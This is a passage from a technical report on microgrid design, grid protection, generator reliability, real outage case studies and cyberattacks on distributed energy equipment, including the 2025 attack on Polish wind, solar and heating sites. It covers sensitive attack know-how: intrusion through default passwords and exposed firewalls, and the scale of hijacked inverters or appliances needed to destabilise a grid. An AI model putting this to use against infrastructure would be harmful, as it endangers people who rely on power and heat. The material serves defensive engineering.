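A switch at the boundary separates the island from the grid. It must open before the island starts supplying itself, or power could flow back into lines that workers are repairing. IEC published a product standard for such equipment, *Switching device for islanding (SDFI)*, in June 2026.

Automatic controls open the switch when the grid's voltage or frequency becomes abnormal. In a planned separation, staff or a controller first adjust local output until almost no power crosses the boundary, so that opening the switch causes little disturbance. Narang and colleagues mention separating early when a storm is coming. A warning of a cyberattack could justify the same step. An intruder may be inside the grid's control system while voltage and frequency are still normal, and the automatic controls would then leave the switch closed. Someone at the site therefore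 needs the authority to open the switch and a way to do it by hand.

An unplanned separation usually leaves the island short of power. Suppose the area inside the boundary is using 2.5 MW, including 1 MW of critical load. The generators are off, the panels are producing 0.8 MW, and the battery inverter can supply at most 1.2 MW. The island is 0.5 MW short and will collapse within moments unless it sheds load. At night the shortage would be 1.3 MW.

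Because the shortage changes from hour to hour, the simplest plan is to drop all 1.5 MW of noncritical load at once and restore parts of it later. In daylight the battery then has to supply only 0.2 MW while the generators start. Relays on the noncritical circuits can drop the load automatically when they measure a low frequency. A central controller could select more precisely what to drop, but its commands might arrive late or not at all.

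### Central, distributed and local control

Droop keeps the island stable from second to second, but an operator or controller still has to decide when to start a generator, how much charge to save for the night and which customers to reconnect. IEEE 2030.7-2017 specifies the functions a microgrid controller must provide, including balancing supply and demand, moving into and out of island mode, and black start. In March 2026 IEEE (2026) approved a project to revise 2030.8, the companion standard for testing these controllers.

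The standard allows different control arrangements. With central control, one computer collects all the measurements and sends instructions to every device. With distributed control, devices exchange information with their neighbors and work out a joint plan. With purely local control, each device follows fixed rules based on what it measures at its own terminals.

| Control scheme | If communications fail | If data or commands are false |
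|---|---|---|
| Central | Devices keep their last instruction or fall back on local rules, if they have any | One compromised controller can misdirect every device |
| Distributed | The network may split into groups that plan separately | One device's false reports can spread to the rest |
| Purely local | Nothing changes | A faulty sensor or altered setting misleads only that device |

Central control makes the best use of fuel when everything works, but its behavior after a failure depends on details that buyers may overlook. For example, a battery that receives a command at noon to charge at 500 kW, and keeps following its last command after the failure, will still be charging after sunset, using power from the diesel generators.

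Distributed control has no single computer to attack, but it is not safe by default. In a simple version, each device repeatedly moves its estimate of some quantity, such as the average battery charge, toward its neighbors' estimates. A device that keeps reporting the same false number will gradually pull all the others to that number. Devices can guard against this by ignoring the highest and lowest reports they receive. This works while few devices are sending false reports, but it would fail if an attacker exploited a flaw shared by most of them.

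Purely local control is the hardest to disrupt remotely but the least efficient. With droop control alone, a battery with two hours of charge left keeps carrying the same share of the load as a full one, and no device can adjust for the next day's cloud cover.

A sensible design uses local rules as the base and adds coordination on top. Ramasubramanian, in *GFM Functional Specifications and Universal Principles*, recommends that inverters coordinate over secure communications but let the system keep running, perhaps less well, when messages are late or missing. This fallback does not protect against false commands. To reduce the harm they can do, each device also needs limits that no message can override, such as a minimum battery charge.

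AI may take over more of the coordination. Jhala and colleagues expect it to help run groups of linked microgrids, where operators have too many options to compare by hand. They warn against training some of these systems on a live grid, because a model that learns by trial and error will sometimes make a terrible decision. Fixed local limits also help here, because they apply whether a bad command comes from an attacker or from the island's own software.

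### Relying on trusted devices during an attack

*Resilience of the electric grid through trustable IoT-coordinated assets* (Nair, Srivastava and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) tests a way to decide which devices to rely on. It simulates a feeder with many solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and flexible appliances, coordinated through a two-level local electricity market. At the lower level, devices offer every minute to produce more or use less. At the upper level, operators combine these offers every five minutes and calculate a schedule that keeps the lines within their limits.

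Separate software called a resilience manager gives each participant a score:

Resilience score = α × commitment + (1 − α) × trustability

Commitment measures how closely the participant has kept to its past schedules. Trustability comes from a program that looks for anomalies in the participant's network traffic, such as unusual message lengths or arrival times. The manager sets the relative weight of the two with α, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a battery that delivers reliably (0.9) but sends suspicious traffic (0.3) scores 0.6. During an attack, the market generally relies more on participants with higher scores.

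In the smallest test, attackers raised demand at ten points by a total of 36 kW and cut off the reports that lower-level managers send to the upper-level manager. The upper-level manager could still send instructions down. Flexible loads across the feeder responded, and the feeder's imports ended up 123 kW lower.

The largest attack on a connected feeder disabled 650 kW of generation at four sites.

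| | Before the attack | After the attack | With coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power imported from the main grid | 1,325 kW | 1,821 kW | 1,328 kW |
| Total demand | 2,064 kW | 2,023 kW | 1,775 kW |
| Operating cost | $10,752 | $11,500 | $14,156 |

Coordination returned imports almost to normal, but customers used 14% less power than before the attack and costs rose by 32%. Nair and colleagues then assumed the same attack on 552 feeders at once, a loss of 359 MW. The frequency of the wider grid settled at 59.6 Hz without coordination and returned to 60 Hz with it. The grid did not black out in either case, so the measured benefit was mainly reduced stress on the main grid, not continued supply to local customers.

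They also added two large diesel generators and ran the feeder as an island, cut off from the main grid. When critical loads were spread along the feeder, the system supplied about 30% of total demand and disconnected the rest. When the critical loads were all in one zone, a single generator met their 430 kW demand. With about 1.7 MW from a military microgrid, 560 kW from a generator and some cuts in customers' use, the feeder kept about 80% of its load. Most of this power came from conventional backup or a neighboring microgrid, so the islanded results provide little evidence of what household devices could do alone.

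The study is carefully engineered, and the team checked its results on several simulators, including one connected to real hardware, but it leaves out the attacks that matter most for this kind of design. It assumes that the channels the resilience managers use to share scores are protected, and it doesn't test what happens if an attacker takes over a manager or sends false instructions through the market. The scores also depend heavily on past behavior, so if thousands of devices shared a flaw but behaved perfectly until the day of the attack, they would all start that day with good scores. The method seems better suited to working around a minority of bad devices than to surviving a common-cause failure.

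### Protection when fault current is low

A short circuit on an ordinary grid draws a very large current, which is how breakers detect it. Inverters limit their current to little more than its normal rating, even during a short circuit. Ferrari, Tolbert and Piesciorovsky (2024) therefore conclude that conventional protection based on high current can't reliably protect an islanded microgrid.

A breaker might normally carry 1,000 amperes and trip instantly at 5,000. With the grid connected, a short circuit might draw 20,000 amperes, and the breaker would open at once. In the island, inverters rated at 1,800 amperes in total may supply at most 2,160. That is too little to trip the breaker instantly, and it is close to what a group of motors draws when starting. The fault could burn for a long time, or the inverters could shut down and black out the whole island instead of one circuit.

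Local sources cause other problems even while the grid is connected. *Design Protection Schemes for 100% Renewable Microgrids* (Wang, Zamzam and Soumitra, 2022) lists two, blinding and sympathetic tripping. In blinding, a local source supplies part of the fault current, so a breaker nearer the grid measures less current and may not open. In sympathetic tripping, a healthy circuit disconnects because its own sources are feeding a fault on a neighboring circuit.

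Running a diesel generator helps, since it can supply more fault current than an inverter of the same size, though still much less than a large grid. Designers can also use relays that compare the current entering a section with the current leaving it, or that react to a drop in voltage. They can also give relays a second group of settings for island mode. A false signal about whether the site is islanded would then select the wrong settings, so the relay should get that signal directly from the boundary switch, not over the general control network. IEEE (2025) released the latest reference, 2030.12, in October 2025. It covers connected operation, islanded operation and the change between them.

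### Black start and reconnection

If the island collapses, it has to restart without outside power. Narang and colleagues found that none of the standards they reviewed in 2022 discussed this process, called black start, in detail, so the designer has to write the procedure. Staff open every breaker, start one grid-forming source from its own battery, and energize a small part of the network. They then add loads in blocks, letting voltage and frequency settle after each one. Ordinary solar inverters join once they have a steady voltage to follow and enough load to use their output.

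Not every grid-forming inverter can restart a system after a blackout. Transformers and motors draw a surge of current when they are first energized, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Grid-Forming Inverters* notes that black-start units need extra design work to supply it. Refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours will also run all at once, so each block of load draws more power than usual when it is reconnected. A battery that can power the whole hospital in normal operation may therefore be too small to restart it.

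Before the island reconnects to the main grid, its voltage wave must line up with the grid's. If the island runs at 60.0 Hz and the grid at 59.9 Hz, the waves drift in and out of step every ten seconds and are within 10 degrees of each other for only about half a second each time. Closing the switch at the wrong moment can send a damaging current through the equipment and twist generator shafts. The controller therefore adjusts the island's voltage and frequency and closes the switch only when the waves match.

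IEEE 1547-2018 requires sources to increase their output gradually after reconnecting. At sites smaller than 500 kilovolt-amperes, units may instead start at random times. Both rules keep thousands of small sources from disturbing a weak grid by returning in the same second. After a cyberattack, the attacker may still be in the grid's control system even when the voltage is steady. Before reconnecting, the site should therefore also wait for the grid operator to confirm, by a route the attacker can't alter, that the operator has regained control.

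### Hidden dependencies on the outside

A microgrid can satisfy all these requirements and still fail on the third day because of something outside its boundary.

| Dependency | How it can stop the island | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel deliveries | The depot has no power, or other customers come first | A larger tank, lower demand, a depot with its own generator |
| Time signals | Clocks drift after satellite signals are lost, so relays compare mismatched readings and devices reject each other's security certificates | An accurate clock on site, protection that works without shared time |
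| Cloud licenses | The controller can't reach the supplier's server and locks some functions | A license that works offline for longer than the planned outage |
| Vendor support | Only the supplier has the passwords, software or spare parts | Copies, spares and trained staff on site |

Fuel contracts are less independent than they look, because many sites in a region may have contracts with the same supplier. Twenty sites like the imaginary town's would together burn about 71,000 liters a day in average weather. A 30,000-liter tanker would have to deliver more than two full loads every day, on roads that may have no working traffic lights. The three-week outage scenario includes no deliveries, so only the fuel already on site counts.

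A designer can remove the dependence on off-site computing early and cheaply. Jhala and colleagues expect many microgrids to favor on-site computers over cloud services for privacy and access, and note that remote sites may lack a reliable connection. On-site software must then work without outside data. For example, a controller that plans battery use from an online weather forecast needs a simpler rule for when the forecast stops arriving.

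They also recommend standard communication methods, which make it easier to replace a failed device with another company's product. That could matter a great deal after an attack on many similar sites, when hundreds of customers may call the same vendor at once. A town with a spare controller, a clean copy of its settings and someone who has practiced installing them can replace a failed controller without waiting for the vendor.

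## Checking how local power supplies performed in real outages

Earthquakes, hurricanes and war have already tested many local power supplies. A useful case study records which loads kept their power, for how long, and what happened at similar sites nearby. Many popular accounts leave out the nearby sites, and some are wrong about which loads kept their power or for how long.

### The Sendai microgrid in 2011

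One of the best-known microgrids belongs to Tohoku Fukushi University in Sendai, Japan. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on March 11, 2011, the microgrid had two 350-kilowatt gas engines, a 200-kilowatt fuel cell, 50 kilowatts of solar panels and a battery. It supplied a hospital, a clinic and nursing homes. Hirose, Shimakage and colleagues give a timeline of events in *The Sendai Microgrid Operational Experience in the Aftermath of the Tohoku Earthquake*. Two of them worked for the company that ran the microgrid.

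As the main grid failed, its voltage fluctuated and then dropped. The microgrid separated as planned, but the abnormal voltage also tripped the gas engines. An operator reached the site three hours later and couldn't restart them, because the batteries that powered their controls were dead. The main battery and the solar panels kept the most sensitive equipment running until about 2 a.m., when the operator had to shut the battery down. Around noon the operator ran a temporary cable to the engine controls from another panel, and the engines started. The microgrid then ran on its own until the main grid returned on the morning of March 14.

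| Load | Time without power |
|---|---|
| Control center | None |
| Clinic and laboratory | 10 hours |
| Hospital | 21 hours |
| Nursing home section with four residents on ventilators | 23 hours |
| Surrounding area | 65 hours |

On the resilience measure used earlier, the hospital lost about 2,100 percent-hours instead of about 6,500. That is a large gain, but smaller than the microgrid's reputation suggests. Microgrid Symposiums' *Sendai Microgrid* mentions a service loss of "a few hours", and Hirose and colleagues describe the supply as uninterrupted, but their own timeline contradicts this. Slides from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan also date the recovery to shortly before noon on March 12. The comparison with the surrounding area also favors the microgrid, because a hospital without one would normally have its own emergency generator.

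The engines could run only because gas kept arriving. The tsunami shut down the city's gas terminal, but a pipeline with strong welded joints survived and brought gas from another region. The designers had left the ventilator patients' section out of the island, so the operator rerouted power there by hand after the university asked for it. The ventilators must have run on something else for the first 23 hours.

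### Hurricanes Sandy, Maria and Fiona

When Hurricane Sandy hit the northeastern United States in 2012, microgrids worked at both Princeton and Co-op City, a housing complex in the Bronx with tens of thousands of residents. Co-op City got its power from its own 40 MW plant. Both sites' plants supplied heat and electricity in normal times, so staff had recent evidence that the equipment worked.

Two Manhattan hospitals, NYU Langone and Bellevue, had backup generators but still had to evacuate hundreds of patients. Bellevue's generators were on the 13th floor, above the flood, but their fuel pumps were in the basement. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up the stairs.

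A hospital that keeps its power during an outage may have to treat more patients than usual. Microgrid Knowledge's *More than Back-up Power* describes one where emergency visits rose from about 300 a day to 500 in the first week, as patients arrived from places that had lost power. A local power supply sized for the hospital's normal demand could therefore be too small.

Hurricane Maria left many communities in Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017 and contributed to an estimated 2,975 excess deaths, according to *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025). A two- or three-week supply of diesel would have run out long before the grid returned. In the mountain town of Adjuntas, the community center Casa Pueblo had solar panels and batteries, and neighbors went there to charge phones and run medical devices. Ordinary grid-following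 rooftop systems produced no power, even in full sun. When Hurricane Fiona blacked out the whole island in 2022, many more homes had batteries and could supply their own power.

The outages in Puerto Rico are good evidence that solar power with storage can keep running after fuel runs out, but they don't reliably show how often such systems work. People notice a lit building in a dark town, but they can't tell a building whose inverter failed from the other dark ones.

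### How often emergency generators fail

Generator records are more useful here because they include failures as well as successes. *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, an NREL report (Marqusee and Stringer, 2023), cites a federal figure that diesel generators provide 85% of the backup power for critical infrastructure in the United States. The report criticizes designers for assuming that a generator with enough fuel will always run.

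An earlier NREL report, Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, gives the chance that a generator starts and keeps running for t hours:

R(t) = A × (1 − F) × e^(−t/M)

Here A is the chance that the generator is not already out of service when the outage begins, F is the chance that it fails to start, and M is the average running time before a failure. For a well-maintained diesel generator, Marqusee and Stringer recommend 99.5% for A, 0.94% for F and 1,100 hours for M. These values give a 73% chance that the generator works throughout a two-week (336-hour) outage.

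The table applies the formula to several types of generator. The 4-day and 10-day columns match two of the attacks in the design basis. The figures for gas engines leave out failures to start.

| Generator | 4 days | 1 week | 10 days | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel, well maintained | 90% | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| Diesel, poorly maintained | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Gas engine under 800 kW | 86% | 80% | 74% | 67% |
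| Gas engine over 800 kW | 94% | 91% | 88% | 85% |

The estimate for poorly maintained generators comes from a survey of 147 generators in Hong Kong, which ran for an average of 61 hours before failing. A generator like these is more likely than not to fail within two days. Other neglected generators may last longer or shorter, but the gap between well and poorly maintained generators is so wide that maintenance probably matters more than any other choice a small site makes.

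In 2020, Marqusee and colleagues gave a well-maintained diesel generator a higher chance of continuing to run, at 90–95% for one week and 75–87% for two. They used one set of maintenance logs, in which generators ran for an average of 1,662 hours before failing. The 2023 report added records from PowerSecure, which operates many microgrids, where the average was 942 hours. The lower estimate is based on more data and is safer to use.

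Over two weeks, generators are far more likely to fail while running than to fail to start. A monthly test that runs the generator for half an hour therefore checks only a small part of the risk. Repairs took an average of 37 hours in normal times, including the wait for parts and technicians, and would probably take longer in a regional emergency.

These percentages don't account for running out of fuel. According to NREL's *Emergency Diesel Generator Backup Power Systems for Military Bases*, the US Army, Navy and Air Force require one to two weeks of backup power, but Marqusee and colleagues found that a base typically stores enough diesel for two to seven days. Even if its generator never failed, a base could miss the requirement without a fuel delivery.

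Solar power avoids the fuel problem but needs storage. pv magazine's *Solar-plus-storage outperforms diesel in US military survival analysis* (2023) reports an NREL analysis in which solar panels with 14 days of storage had a more than 95% chance of lasting two weeks, compared with about 80% for diesel generators. Few towns could afford that much storage in ordinary batteries.

### Separate generators or a shared network

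Military bases have usually given each important building its own generator, an extreme form of decentralization in which no building depends on another. Marqusee and colleagues compared this arrangement with a microgrid in which a group of larger generators, including one spare, supplies all the buildings.

By the end of a simulated two-week outage, nearly 20% of the buildings with their own generators had lost power. The microgrid left about 1% to 2% of the load without power, depending on the size of the base, and its operators could choose which buildings to cut off. The microgrid does better because its generators share the load. Critical demand is below its peak most of the time, so several generators can usually fail before anyone loses power.

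Even if each building has a second generator, some buildings may still lose power. If each generator has an 80% chance of lasting two weeks, a building with two has a 96% chance of keeping its power for that long, but the chance that 40 such buildings all do so is only about 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to the imaginary town's plan, which needs two of its three generators to meet peak demand. If each has a 73% chance of lasting two weeks, the chance that at least two do is 82%. A fourth generator would raise that to 93%. If the town can cut its demand far enough to run on one generator, with the battery covering brief peaks, the chance that at least one of the three lasts two weeks is 98%.

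These results favor sharing generators over keeping them separate, but they cover only ordinary breakdowns. Marqusee and colleagues point out that a stand-alone generator needs no communication network, while a microgrid is open to cyberattack. Suppose attackers could shut down the whole microgrid for two weeks but couldn't affect separate generators. With average losses of 2% for an intact microgrid and 20% for separate generators, the microgrid would still lose less on average unless the attackers had more than about an 18% chance of succeeding. But if they did succeed, every building would lose power at once. A site can reduce that risk by making sure staff can connect a generator directly to the most important building by hand.

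### Ukraine under bombardment

Ukraine is replacing part of its central power system while Russia attacks it. Before 2022 the country had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that operators could call on when needed, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* reports that in mid-January 2026 demand reached 18 GW while the system could supply only about 11 GW. Parts of the country, including Kyiv, lost power for 17 hours a day or more.

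The Ukrainian government's response includes small gas-fired plants, many of which produce both electricity and heat. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) counted 1.4 GW of distributed gas generation in early February, nearly 60% of it built by private investors. By July the ministry put the total at about 1.8 GW, with another 532 MW under construction and more than 600 MW of storage.

That 1.8 GW equals only about a quarter of January's shortfall. The total gives little indication of how much capacity can island. Of the 1.4 GW installed by February, 1.1 GW was connected to the grid and only 0.3 GW was for the owners' own use. A grid-connected plant adds to the general supply, but it may stop when the local grid fails unless its owner has equipped it to island.

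Two neighboring towns provide a closer comparison. *Cities of missed opportunities* (2026), by Ukrainian journalists at NGL.media, describes how both received free units that burn gas to make electricity and heat.

| | Zviahel | Berdychiv |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Units received | 2 | 5 |
| Share of the heating company's needs they could cover | About 25% | 40% |
| Units working in the winter of 2025–26 | 2 | 0 |
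| Heating during power cuts | Continued in districts served by the units | Failed |

Berdychiv had more equipment but ran out of money for the gas connections after spending 15.6 million hryvnias. Zviahel spent almost 3 million and started its units in early November 2025. The journalists chose these towns to illustrate a contrast, so we can't estimate the average benefit from them. But they do show that a town can keep its heating running during a power cut if even a small local supply reaches the pumps.

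Berdychiv's problem was common. NGL.media collected regional data on 137 donated units and found that only 59% had gone into operation. Mykola Kolomyichenko, a former official of the state energy efficiency agency, believes the true share is below half, because some units that officials count as operating do not run. Units often sat idle for the same reasons, a lack of money and a lack of specialists, so these were common-cause failures that involved no attacker. Owners also depended on the manufacturer's staff to start the units, and sometimes waited over a month for them to come.

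Local government is another bottleneck. Only 69 Ukrainian municipalities, about 5%, had approved local energy plans, according to an analysis cited in *Pen Pushers Help Engineers Keep Ukraine's Lights On* (Odarchenko, 2026). The analysis attributed this more to municipalities' limited ability to prepare projects than to a lack of funds. This supports the objection that small operators struggle with work a large utility could do routinely, although a national team of engineers could have helped all the municipalities.

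Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine promised 4 gigawatts of new power* (2026) reports that the city of Zhytomyr, which invested early in combined heat and power, kept its electricity longer than Kyiv did during attacks that caused blackouts there. Zhytomyr is much smaller, and Russia may have attacked it less, so the difference can't be attributed to local generation alone.

The shortage continued into the next winter. УНН's *Корецкий призвал ускорить запуск объектов распределённой генерации и защиту критической инфраструктуры Украины* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the prime minister called for a faster launch of distributed plants in November, as the country prepared for a day of round-the-clock outage schedules. Бондаренко's *Рекорды есть, стабильности нет* (2026) reports that a week later a former head of the national grid company called the program a de facto failure. That seems fair if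 the aim was to get through the winter without power cuts, but it is too harsh on the working units, which kept heat on in places like Zviahel.

### From storms and missiles to cyberattacks

None of these supplies had to island during a cyberattack on its grid. The outages caused by cyberattacks in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 ended when utility staff restored the central grid, so they don't provide evidence about islanding either. Past disasters therefore don't show whether a microgrid would separate in time while attackers were active in the surrounding grid's control system.

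Much of the record still applies, because a flat starter battery or an empty tank stops a generator whatever caused the blackout. The Sendai engines tripped because the grid's voltage became abnormal before it disappeared, and a cyberattack could disturb the voltage in the same way. Designers should therefore check that local generators can keep running through such a disturbance, or restart without help afterward.

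A cyberattack may be easier to survive in one respect, because it doesn't flood basements or block roads. Fuel and repair crews could therefore arrive sooner than they did after Sandy or the Sendai earthquake. This advantage shrinks if the attack also disables phones and fuel depots, as in the long regional outage.

The evidence is weakest on how many units would fail together. According to the IEA, Russia used 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones against Ukraine's energy infrastructure in 2025. The IEA says distributed equipment is harder to target and easier to restore, but warns that it creates thousands of possible entry points for hackers. An attack on shared software would not have to hit each site separately, as missiles do.

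NREL's formula has the same limit because it assumes that generators fail independently. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of disabling all the town's generators through a flaw in their controllers. The chance that at least two of the three generators keep running for two weeks then falls from 82% to 73%. A fourth generator with the same controller raises it to 84%, but adding more cannot raise it above 90%.

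Keeping one generator off the network, with controls that staff can operate by hand, is a cheaper precaution. The town might then still have a working generator if an attack disabled the other two. If the town can run on one generator, its chance of getting through the two weeks rises from 88% to 95% without a fourth.

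## Securing the devices in a distributed grid

A town can keep one generator off the network as a backup, but most equipment in a distributed grid needs a connection to work. Wind and solar farms send output data to the grid operator, manufacturers send updates to inverters, and virtual power plants control when batteries charge. On December 29, 2025, hackers used connections like these to attack at least 30 sites in Poland. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*, the security firm Dragos considers this the first major cyberattack on distributed energy resources, the small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected to local grids.

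### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, wrote the two fullest accounts of the attacks, *Energy Sector Incident Report* in January 2026 and *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* in August. The reports describe attacks on four kinds of target during a spell of snow and hard frost.

| Target | What the attackers did | Effect on energy supply |
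|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers and communication equipment | Grid operators lost contact, but generation continued |
| Large plant heating nearly 500,000 customers | Tried to erase the plant's data | None, because security software blocked the attempt |
| Manufacturing company | Ran a program that destroys files | None |
| Smaller plant heating 50,000 residents | Stopped industrial controllers | A turbine stopped briefly, but customers kept heat and power |

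Each farm joins the grid at an unmanned substation. A controller there passes measurements and commands between the farm and the grid operator, and engineers log in remotely through a firewall. At every farm, the firewall's login page was open to the internet and required no second proof of identity. The attackers reset the firewalls and erased most of the evidence, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got in. Some firewalls had serious flaws that went unfixed for long periods. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms.

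The attackers then used default passwords to access most of the equipment inside. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, deleted the files on others, and changed the settings of communication devices to slow down repairs. The destruction was at least partly automated and went through the devices at each site in order of network address. Some of the computers that display a substation's status had their own passwords, which the attackers tried and failed to guess, and those computers were left undamaged.

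The farms kept generating power because they did not need the lost connection to do so. The attackers' access might have let them interrupt generation too, but CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. As with the British power plant, the lost output would have been small enough for the rest of the grid to replace.

This supports the claim that small units limit the damage, but not the claim that an intruder who takes over one site will have trouble reaching the others. Losing contact also meant that, until technicians repaired the controllers, grid operators could not remotely tell the farms to cut their output or help control voltage. That could matter a great deal on a day like the one when Iberia lost power.

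### From a wind farm to a heat and power plant

At the smaller heating plant, the attackers did stop physical equipment. They began at a wind farm's firewall and moved to a cellular router on a private mobile network, which the local grid operator used to communicate with small power sites. The network let any device contact any other. Through it, the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password and was also connected to the plant's control network.

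The attackers explored the plant's network for about a week. Early on December 29 they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and set new passwords to lock the staff out. The staff began restoring the system at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still inside. The outage was short because the staff reset the controllers and reloaded backup copies of the programs, but the reset also erased the controllers' logs.

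The plant's operators blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way at the time, and they reported it only for information. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* adds that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a factory reset. Other unexplained stoppages at small plants may have been attacks, so published counts of attacks are probably too low.

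CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that reached an industrial control system through a private mobile network. It found the same open configuration at many Polish companies and believes it is common abroad. The wind farm and the heating plant had no direct relationship, but the shared network made the plant's safety depend partly on the farm's firewall. This is the weakest-link problem described earlier, and both owners may have been unaware of this dependence.

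### Who attacked Poland, and whether they used AI

CERT Polska linked the servers and routers used in the attacks described in the January report to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The FBI connects that group to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. The security firm ESET instead blamed Sandworm, the Russian state group that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). Dragos attributed the attacks to ELECTRUM with medium confidence. CERT Polska noticed similarities to Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to show that Sandworm took part.

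In July 2026 the UK and the European Union formally attributed the attack to Center 16 and imposed sanctions, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska's August report does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone. The dispute over attribution makes little difference to a designer, because every suspect is a state-backed group that can prepare for months, the same kind of attacker assumed earlier for many similar sites.

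Accounts of the potential harm also differ. ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU impose first simultaneous cyber sanctions* reports the UK government's assessment that the attack could have cut off electricity to about 500,000 people, while Ormiston (2026), in *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'*, describes a threat to the heating of up to 500,000. The second account fits CERT Polska's findings better, because the large plant supplied heat to nearly 500,000 customers.

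CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the file-destroying program used at the manufacturing company. Part of the program contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and a shortcut apparently meant to save time made it slower. Neither report mentions AI in the attacks on the farms or heating plants, so the Polish campaign doesn't count as an AI-enabled attack on the grid, though it is good evidence about weaknesses in distributed equipment.

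The attackers also made mistakes that a capable AI agent might have avoided. At the farms, their automated process for destroying devices skipped the rest of a group as soon as one attempt failed. At the smaller plant, they could not connect to some motor drives, most likely because they had not studied the network closely enough.

### How small devices could disturb a whole grid

An attacker who controls enough inverters, batteries, car chargers or appliances could switch them all at once and upset the balance between supply and demand. Just after a sudden loss of supply, the grid's frequency falls at a rate of roughly

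Rate of fall = f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. Suppose a 50 Hz grid that stores 1,500 gigawatt-seconds loses 3 gigawatts (GW). Its frequency starts to fall by 0.05 Hz per second, so it would take about 20 seconds to reach 49 Hz even if nothing responded. A grid with a tenth of the stored energy would get there in two seconds, which leaves very little time for reserves to act.

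A sudden rise in demand has the same effect as a loss of supply. Switching on about 270,000 car chargers of 11 kW each would add 3 GW of demand. A home battery can change the balance by twice its power rating, because switching from discharging at 5 kW to charging at 5 kW is a change of 10 kW, so 300,000 such batteries could shift the balance by 3 GW. An attacker could also overload particular lines by changing where power flows, or use inverters to push the voltage up and down.

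In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) studied attacks that use a botnet, a group of hacked devices under one attacker's control. The devices were internet-connected appliances that use a lot of power, such as air conditioners and heaters. They simulated five versions of the attack on models of real grids and found that it could cause local outages, large blackouts in the worst cases, and higher operating costs that benefited a few utilities. The attacker never has to enter a utility's network, so the utility's own security offers no protection.

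Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that this work had left out protections that grids already have, such as automatic load shedding. In their simulation of a large North American grid, these protections limited the damage and made a widespread blackout much harder to cause. Load shedding would still leave some customers without power.

One of the researchers who had defended the grid's protections later helped write *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah), which challenges those protections and argues that an intelligent attacker could do more harm than the earlier simulations suggested. Natural faults aren't timed to do the most damage, so protections that cope with them may fail against someone who knows the grid well. AI could make that knowledge easier to gather, though these studies did not test this.

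All three studies are simulations, and their results depend heavily on how stressed the grid is and how its protections are set. Judging by these simulations, a randomly timed attack through appliances would probably cause local or controlled outages, while a well-planned one on a strained grid could be much worse.

### Solar inverters and their makers' clouds

Solar inverters may be easier to control in large numbers than appliances, because a few companies can reach millions of them. The security firm Forescout examined equipment from six leading manufacturers and found 46 new flaws in products from three: Sungrow, Growatt and the German company SMA. Some of the flaws could have let attackers take over an entire fleet of inverters. The manufacturers have since fixed them.

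Forescout also reviewed 93 flaws that were already public. Only 15% were in the inverters themselves, while 38% were in devices that monitor solar systems and 25% were in the cloud services behind them. An owner who buys a well-built inverter may still depend on a badly protected cloud service.

The consultancy DNV reached similar conclusions in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a risk assessment for SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's trade association. In its inspections, DNV often found default passwords at solar plants of all sizes. For rooftop systems, the manufacturer, the installer, a virtual power plant and a smart-home app may all have some control over the same inverter. Manufacturers usually need the most control, because they change settings and install updates. DNV estimated that over 90% of small systems are online, partly because some manufacturers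 limit the warranty on systems that are offline.

To calculate how much power each company could affect, DNV assumed more cautiously that manufacturers could remotely access 70% of their inverters. On that assumption, seven manufacturers could each control more than 10 GW in Europe in 2023. Huawei had shipped 114 GW to Europe since 2015, so it would be able to control about 80 GW. The true figures may be lower, because DNV assumed that anyone with remote access could also send commands, and some manufacturers restrict this.

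There is less agreement about how much an attacker would need. In an interview with the broadcaster DW, Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, an industry group, put it at roughly 10 GW. The table compares his estimate with others and with a real accident.

| Power lost or controlled | Effect on the European grid | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2.66 GW | Frequency fell to about 49.88 Hz when two French nuclear plants tripped in 2023, with no load shedding | SolarPower Europe |
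| 3 GW | Potentially "significant implications" in DNV's simulations | SolarPower Europe |
| 4.5 GW | Frequency falls to 49 Hz, which requires load shedding | Forescout, citing earlier research |
| 10 GW | Major disruption | Podewils |

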